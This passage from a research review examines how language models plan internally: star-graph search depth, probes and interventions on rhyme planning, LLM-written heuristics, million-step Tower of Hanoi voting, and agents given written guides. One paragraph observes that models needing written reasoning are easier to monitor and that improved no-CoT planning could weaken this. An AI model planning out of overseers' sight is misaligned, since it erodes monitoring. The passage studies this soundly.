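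For finding paths, layers can do better than one step each. Suppose every point on a map stores which points are one step away. If A stores B, and B stores C, the next layer can combine the two and record that A leads to C. The layer after that can combine two-step paths into four-step ones, so the reach doubles each time. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

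1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

Eight layers therefore allow 33 steps. The formula describes what a network with suitable weights can do, but training may not find those weights.

### Star graphs

The puzzle uses a *star graph*, which has a central point and several branches of equal length. The model receives the centre, a target at the end of one branch, and a shuffled list of connections between numbered points. It has to name the first point on the way from the centre to the target.

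For example, suppose the centre is 5, the target is 9 and the connections are:

2–9, 5–4, 8–3, 6–2, 5–1, 7–0, 1–8, 5–6, 4–7

The first step could be to 1, 4 or 6, which look the same locally because each is connected to the centre and one other point. The solver has to trace the path back from the target, 9, to 2 and then to 6, which is next to the centre, so the answer is 6. This puzzle has a *depth* of 3, the number of connections between the centre and the target. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first point because after that there is only one way forward from each point.

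Each model was trained on puzzles of a single depth and rewarded only for the correct answer. A model that traces back three of six connections along the right branch still has to guess the first point, so training does little to reinforce this partial strategy.

Random guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

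Here k is the number of branches. With four branches, 25% accuracy gives a skill of 0, and 62.5% gives 0.5. The experiments used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and a model counted as reaching a depth if it clearly beat guessing with at least one of these branch counts.

| Model | Training puzzles | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
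| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None; three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer first learned to name any point next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% at depth 3, except with ten branches. At depth 4, it memorised the training puzzles instead. Increasing its layers from 8 to 16 or 32 didn't help, which is strong evidence that the number of layers wasn't the obstacle.

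GPT-5.4 reached depth 7 with its hidden reasoning switched off, meaning that it beat chance at that depth. It did not solve the puzzle reliably there, since its average skill had already fallen from 0.82 at depth 5 to 0.63 at depth 6.

#### How firm is the ceiling?

The exact depth limits are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-4o solved depth 5 with two, three, five and ten branches but did no better than chance with four. Difficulty can't easily explain this, so some training runs probably find the strategy by luck. Qwen3-32B succeeded in only two of its five runs at depth 5. If each run at depth 6 also had a 40% chance of success, all five would fail about 8% of the time. Repeating the runs from different random starts would show how sharp the limit is.

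GPT-4o's training set is also very small, at 100 puzzles. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit of its performance, but they think this is unlikely because performance drops so abruptly and because more data did not help the open models.

The strict threshold also understates GPT-5.4's planning ability. Without examples, the model met the threshold only up to depth 5, but its skill was still positive at depth 6 for every number of branches. The depth-6 scores imply about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing, so it was almost certainly doing some planning at that depth too.

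GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked facts. This is a different task, so the result doesn't provide a new depth for star graphs, but it makes a depth of seven a poor estimate of the current limit.

Models have improved more slowly without written reasoning than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues think the depth limit helps safety, because a model that has to write down a complex plan is easier to monitor. This benefit could shrink as models get better at planning without writing.

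### Working at depths where training failed

Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on puzzles of depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. But the best models trained only on depth 5 still beat chance at depth 8. (The abstract gives eight as the limit, while a later passage implies nine for GPT-4o.)

This is the study's best evidence that learning a strategy and executing it are separate problems. A model that can solve some depth-8 puzzles after training on shorter ones must have enough layers to solve them. Training directly on depth 8 failed because the model didn't learn the strategy that way.

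Skill still declined as the puzzles became deeper. When Qwen2.5-7B, trained on depth 3, was given deeper puzzles, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch but too far from the centre. It was apparently tracing the path back from the target and stopping too soon. If it had reverted to guessing, it would have named points next to the centre, usually on the wrong branch.

The small transformer's attention also suggests that it worked backwards from the target. When it solved puzzles with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the centre. With four or five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and the higher layers to points closer to the centre. When it failed, its attention spread almost evenly over all the branches. This pattern doesn't prove that the model used the path in that order, because attention to a point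 doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

Xu and colleagues then taught the small transformer the strategy. They first trained it to write the whole path back from the target, a method that let larger models solve puzzles of depth 20. They then removed the written points one at a time until only the answer remained. With two branches, the model could solve puzzles up to depth 6 without writing any of the path, compared with depth 3 before this training. With three or more branches, it still failed at depth 4. Teaching the strategy removed only part of the difficulty, and the small network may not have had the capacity to do the rest of the work internally.

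### Learning from a mixture of depths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had earlier obtained far greater depths from even smaller models. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, they trained a six-layer transformer on networks of one-way connections, again asking only for the next point on the way to a goal. Their training set contained equal shares of problems for each look-ahead distance from 1 to 20 steps, and the model became nearly perfect across this range. Xu and colleagues cite the result as near-perfect look-ahead of at least 15 steps.

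Xu and colleagues call this mixture an implicit curriculum. The easy problems gave the model something to learn first, even though the problems didn't arrive in order of difficulty. A model that can look two steps ahead already solves some of the problems, and extending the same method by one step solves more. A model trained only on depth-8 problems gets no such intermediate rewards.

Saparov and colleagues also studied how the trained model worked by changing individual attention weights and inputs and checking which changes affected the answer. In most cases they could reconstruct the doubling method described above, in which each layer combines shorter paths into longer ones. The model didn't always combine the longest paths available, probably because it had more layers than it needed for the training problems. This may be why a model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve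 those with 13 and 14 steps but not longer ones.

The contrast between the two studies fits the idea that shallow problems help a model learn the strategy, but other differences could also explain it. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, almost 9,000 times as many as Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer. Their network also let every token attend to every other, while an ordinary language model lets a token attend only to earlier ones. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network on the same number of star graphs, once at depth 8 only and once at a mixture of depths.

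A mixture of depths also has limits. As Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the networks to be searched, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did not learn more reliably. Ordinary random networks so rarely require long look-ahead that they gave the model too few examples to learn it. Text from the internet may have the same problem if looking far ahead rarely helps to predict it.

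### Finding a plan inside a model

A correct answer on a star graph is itself evidence of planning, but a model writing ordinary text could reach a good ending either by planning for it or by improvising one word at a time. Researchers therefore have to look at the model's internal activations to tell which it did.

One method of looking for planning is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a later word from the model's activations at an earlier point. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs, though the task requires no planning.

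Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a case of planning inside the network when models completed rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma 3 27B produce the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect on any other model, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

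#### Planning towards the wrong answer

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for planning. An internal feature must point to a particular later word, and suppressing that feature early must remove the word and change the text leading up to it. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They could classify 24 of the tasks, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The model also improvised on a rhyming couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme.

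The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some of its failures, it planned for the wrong thing. One task asked for a formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features pointing to the 2 in the correct formula and others pointing to a minus sign in an incorrect one, and it wrote the incorrect formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. Another task was to form the largest number from a list of digits. The instruction-tuned version planned to sort the digits, while the base version planned to use the "max" function and never sorted them.

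Evidence that a model is planning therefore doesn't show that its strategy is good. In the tetrahedral case, the base model could produce the right formula but followed a competing plan, so the error was in which plan it chose rather than in how it carried the plan out.

#### How common is planning?

Maar and colleagues used a simpler test on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added a multiple of it at a single token near the end of a new line. This changed both the final rhyme and some of the words before it. In question answering, pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" instead of "an" more often, before it reached the noun. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in small models.

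That conclusion is too strong for planning far ahead. In most of the models, the intervention worked only when applied to the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme. Changing the model's representation of that word is much like changing the prompt, so we would expect the rhyme to change. Changes in the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of useful preparation in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the planned rhyme, the new words leading up to it didn't make the new rhyme easier to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model could plan one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an", but it rarely planned several tokens ahead.

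### A strategy in the weights and a strategy in words

The star-graph models learned the strategy in training, whereas in the experiments with dispatching rules, UCB and the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt described the strategy in words. A model might execute a strategy well after learning it in training but be unable to do the same calculation internally from a written description. The three examples given to GPT-5.4 don't test this, because they showed correct answers without explaining how to find them.

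The depth limit is also unlikely to explain most failures with dispatching rules. Picking the shortest of several processing times doesn't require tracing a long chain of connections, and models in many of the other experiments could write out their reasoning.

Xu and colleagues' prompt for written reasoning explains how to trace the path back from the target. A direct test could add that explanation to the prompt that asks only for the answer, and see whether GPT-4o reaches greater depths without training on the task. If it still failed at depth 6, where the version trained on depth 5 does better than chance, a lack of layers could not be the reason. The model would have enough layers to execute the strategy in its prompt, but would be unable to apply it without writing out its reasoning.

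## Other ways of giving the strategy: simulation, code, single steps and written guides

When a model does badly with a strategy written in its prompt, an experimenter can give it the strategy in another form and repeat the test. If the model then succeeds, the strategy was probably sound and the original form was the problem. But a new form usually brings extra help, such as more information, more attempts or better tools, which could raise the score even if the model still ignored the strategy.

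### Simulated futures instead of a rule

Cao and Yuan designed ReflecSched for models that schedule badly even with the best dispatching rule in the prompt. It runs the rules in a simulator and turns the results into advice. Each time a new job, a breakdown or another event disturbs the factory, the system goes through these steps:

1. A program simulates many ways in which the schedule could continue. At every decision in a simulation, it picks one of the 24 rules at random and takes the action that rule prescribes.
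2. It repeats this over several time spans, starting with the longest. For the shortest span, it tries every action available now and simulates what could follow.
3. For each span, the model compares the simulation that finished earliest with the one that finished latest, and writes a short piece of advice, such as to keep a machine free for a later job.
4. The model schedules with this advice and the current state in its prompt until the next disturbance.

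Cao and Yuan compared ReflecSched with direct prompting on the 38 instances of GEN-Bench, using five older models. ReflecSched produced a shorter schedule on 71.35% of instances on average and lowered the average RPD by 2.755 percentage points. It used about twice as many tokens on small instances but 15% fewer on normal ones, because the advice replaced a long description of the jobs.

They also found no significant difference between ReflecSched and the best of the 24 rules on each instance (p = 0.81 for normal instances and 0.12 for small ones). This doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The average deviation on small instances was 0.93%, and a test on only 18 of them could have missed a real difference. On normal instances the deviation was only 0.06%, which is impressive because the best rule for each instance was chosen in hindsight.

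ReflecSched doesn't show that the model can use the best rule in another form, though, because the model never receives that rule. It receives the consequences of different choices, which a directly prompted model would have to work out for itself. These consequences come from simulations that switch rules at random, so a simulation covering five decisions has a 1 in 331,776 chance of using the same rule for all five. The simulations assume no further disturbances, so they don't reveal future breakdowns or arrivals.

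The model seems to act on the advice. When Cao and Yuan gave Qwen3-8B misleading advice by swapping the best and worst simulations, its schedules became much worse. Generic advice that wasn't based on the current problem also led to worse schedules than the real advice. If the model had been scheduling as it usually does, regardless of the advice, these changes should have made little difference.

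It's less clear how much the model contributes. A program could skip the written advice and take whichever action led to the shortest simulated schedules. Cao and Yuan relate ReflecSched to this classical method but don't compare the two. Their baselines are dispatching rules and evolved or trained schedulers. If the simple program did equally well, ReflecSched's performance would be due to the simulations.

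### Heuristics written as code

In planning research, a heuristic is a function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal, like h in the 8-puzzle formula. A search program uses it to decide what to explore first. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write such functions in Python for eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. Each model wrote 25 functions per kind, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training problems.

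With DeepSeek-R1's functions, a simple search program solved 373 of 720 new problems, compared with 243 when it used a standard general-purpose heuristic. Many of these problems were much larger than the training ones. In Blocksworld, for example, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. A bad function could slow the search or keep it from finding a plan, but it couldn't produce an illegal plan, because the search program only considers legal actions. DeepSeek-R1's 200 functions cost about $6 in total.

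#### Proving that a heuristic is safe

The search program in that study accepted any plan that worked, however long. Finding the shortest plan requires more care, because a heuristic that overestimates the remaining distance can steer the search away from the best route. No number of examples can establish that a function never overestimates. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write a proof with each heuristic in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof has to establish two facts:

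h(s) = 0 if s is a goal

h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′) if one action leads from s to s′

The value can then fall by at most one per action and must reach zero at the goal, so no plan can have fewer actions than the starting value.

For a lift that has to deliver passengers, the model wrote

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding and F is the number of other floors that the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1. One passenger is waiting there and another on floor 2, both going to floor 3, and a third is riding to floor 2. The formula gives 2 × 2 + 1 + 2 = 7. The shortest plan does take seven actions: two to board, three to leave and two to move the lift.

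GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the 13 kinds of problem, at an average cost of about $17. With them, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test problems within five minutes each, while Scorpion, a leading general-purpose planner, solved 272. More than half of this lead came from one kind of problem. But LeanPlan also did better overall on three kinds that the researchers had kept private until the experiment, so the model can't have simply recalled published solutions for those.

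In both studies, the model had to find the strategy and a program executed it, which is the reverse of giving a model a known rule to execute. The results show that models can write useful strategies for problems much larger than their examples. Neither study had the models apply their own heuristics without a program, so it's unclear how much the program improved on what they could do alone.

#### When asking for heuristics backfires

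Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, found that asking models for clever code can do harm. They had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, then ran the programs on 4,577 instances. In one setup, the model only had to describe the problem's conditions and objective in Python, and OR-Tools, an existing optimisation package, did the search. In one version of the prompt, they asked for a correct program, and in another they also asked for techniques to speed up the search.

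The second prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy when writing OR-Tools programs, from 43.9% of instances solved correctly to 36.5%. The effects on GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro were small and went in both directions.

One common fault was a limit on the answer that the model had not proved. If the program caps the answer at 50 when the best answer is 60, OR-Tools can never find it. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points on problems where it added such limits, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose by 2.8 points, apparently because its limits were more often valid.

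This is compatible with the success of the two planning systems. Their heuristics guide a search whose rules the model can't change, and the researchers either chose the best of 25 functions or required a proof. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model's tricks could change the problem, and the checks before the final test only covered whether a program ran and returned an answer in the right format.

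The language of the program mattered more than the request for speed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 70.2% of instances when it described the problems to OR-Tools in Python, but only 52.2% when it used MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. The solver was the same in both cases, so the difference must come largely from how well the model could express the problem in each language.

Writing code for a known dispatching rule should be much easier than writing the programs in these studies, because the rule takes only a few lines. Correct code prevents slips in execution and so reduces the strategy-use gap to zero, but the model still has to translate the instructions into code correctly. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong results from the OR-Tools programs and attributed 38% to conditions that the model had dropped from a long description. In another 16%, the model had treated the problem as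 a more famous one that it resembled.

### One step per prompt

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) left the execution to a model but divided it into the smallest possible pieces. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length.

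Every prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give one move and the resulting position, and a program put both into the next prompt. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were wrong more often than usual. It collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and mistakes are independent. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

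1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, taking one answer per move gives practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. If p is only 99%, a lead of three gives a 34% chance and a lead of four gives 99%. A small increase in the number of votes can therefore make up for a much higher error rate.

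The system needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini over the other commercial models they considered saved thousands of dollars. A short program can produce the same moves at almost no cost, but the aim was to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure.

This success is good evidence that the earlier failures with about eight disks didn't happen because the model couldn't apply the strategy to a single position. It's harder to tell which change made the difference, because the strategy was also in a form the model could apply from the current position, which made it more convenient than the recursive pseudocode.

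Voting was probably essential. The model made an error in roughly one answer in a thousand. At that rate, without voting, it would complete all 511 moves for nine disks about 60% of the time and all 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time. Short prompts alone would have taken the model only slightly beyond the point where the older reasoning models collapsed. But short prompts make voting practical, because two answers with hundreds of moves each will rarely match exactly.

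#### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting failed on the "hard steps" in Checker Jumping, where most of a model's answers were wrong. In the errors that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, o4-mini usually chose a correct move but then wrote the new board incorrectly. A typical mistake was to leave out one checker from a long row of identical red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These errors suggest that failure to use the strategy wasn't the main problem.

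A program that updated the board would probably remove most of these errors, since the model would only have to choose the move. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest giving each checker its own number, but they didn't test this. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk already has a number, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong moves.

Their look-ahead method relied on the model to track the board. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs but used an average of about seven million tokens for 195 moves, or 36,000 per move.

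### Written guides for agents

An organisation can write down how it usually does office work, even though such work rarely has a provably best strategy. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, tested whether such descriptions help agents, which are models that use software tools over many turns. The agents attempted 600 simulated business tasks in six areas, including sales, finance and human resources. Normally they had to search for the software commands they needed. The guided version gave them a fixed list of commands for the area and a description of its usual workflows.

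| Model | Tasks completed, no guide | Tasks completed, guide and command list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 38% |

Haiku, the weakest of the three, did better with the guide than Opus did without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's text gives lower scores without the guide than its table does, 29% for Opus and 5% for Haiku. If the table is right, Haiku's lead is five points, which could be partly luck because each agent attempted each task only once. The table also shows Haiku's score in human resources falling from 9% to 4% with the guide, although the text reports an improvement in every area.

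The written guide may not account for most of the improvement. Cao and Liu built each command list from the commands that the 100 test tasks in that area required, so the agent no longer had to find them or rule out irrelevant ones. The list alone could help a great deal, even without a description of the workflow. Testing the list without the guide, and the guide with the usual search for commands, would separate the two effects.

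Cao and Liu also had Opus do most of the work and assigned one type of decision to Haiku, which gives some idea of where weaker models struggle. The overall score fell from 33% to 19% when Haiku decided whether to search, act or stop. It fell to 26% when Haiku chose the command and to 23% when Haiku filled in the command's details. A workflow description could help with the first type of decision, but an agent that knows the right next step can still enter the wrong customer number.

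#### Advice to follow a plan, or a program that enforces it

A program can also force an agent to follow a plan. Oota and colleagues compared agents with no plan, agents with their own plan in the prompt, and agents with a program that ran their plan and handed them its parts. The table shows the percentage of household tasks each group completed in ALFWorld, a simulated home.

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
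|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Program runs a fixed plan | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Program runs a tree of subgoals | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Program runs several plans and keeps the best result | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference. Oota and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92%, but the higher figure comes from running several plans, which gives the agent extra attempts. The fixed plan is a better test of adherence because the program runs it once and never revises it. Enforcing the fixed plan helped Gemma greatly, DeepSeek moderately and Qwen hardly at all. The tree of subgoals helped all three more, but it also changes the plan's structure and divides the work among several workers.

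The researchers also checked how often agents with a plan in the prompt carried out its steps in order. Excluding one of the two web-browsing tests, they did so 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. In ALFWorld, they followed plans of four or five steps in order 37% to 50% of the time, but plans of six or seven steps 5% to 21% of the time.

These percentages are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human judges, and the judges' agreement with each other was about as low. Skipping a step can also be sensible. For example, if the plan is to search three drawers for a cup and the cup is in the first one, a good agent won't open the other two.

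Enforcement doesn't help an agent choose a good plan, either. When DeepSeek chose among the four planning methods itself and a program enforced its choice, it completed 72% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92% when it always ran several plans.

### What each route leaves to the model

The four routes take different parts of the work off the model:

| Route | Tracking the state | Calculating | Keeping to the strategy | Writing a long answer |
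|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated futures | Program | Mostly program | Model | Not needed |
| Strategy as code | Program | Program | Program | Only the code |
| Single steps with votes | Model, one update at a time | Model | Model, with votes | Not needed |
| Written guide | Model, over many turns | Model | Model | Often needed |

Code is the most reliable method when a rule is known and easy to express. But it reveals little about why a model failed to apply the rule itself, because it takes every part of the execution away from the model at once. Single steps are more informative because the model still has to read the position, apply the strategy and choose the move.

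On PDR-Bench, models did worse than the rule even with a separate prompt for each decision, a simulator to track the factory and a vote among five answers. So the gap can't be explained by long answers or by models losing track of the factory's state. The remaining possible explanations are misreading, miscalculation, failure to follow the rule and the ambiguous prompt.

To narrow down why a model fails, an experimenter could have a program calculate the rule's score for every candidate and put the scores in the prompt, much as Baek and colleagues did with recommended stock orders. The model would then only have to pick the candidate with the best score. If it often picked another one even when the prompt required the rule, the problem would be that it doesn't follow the rule.
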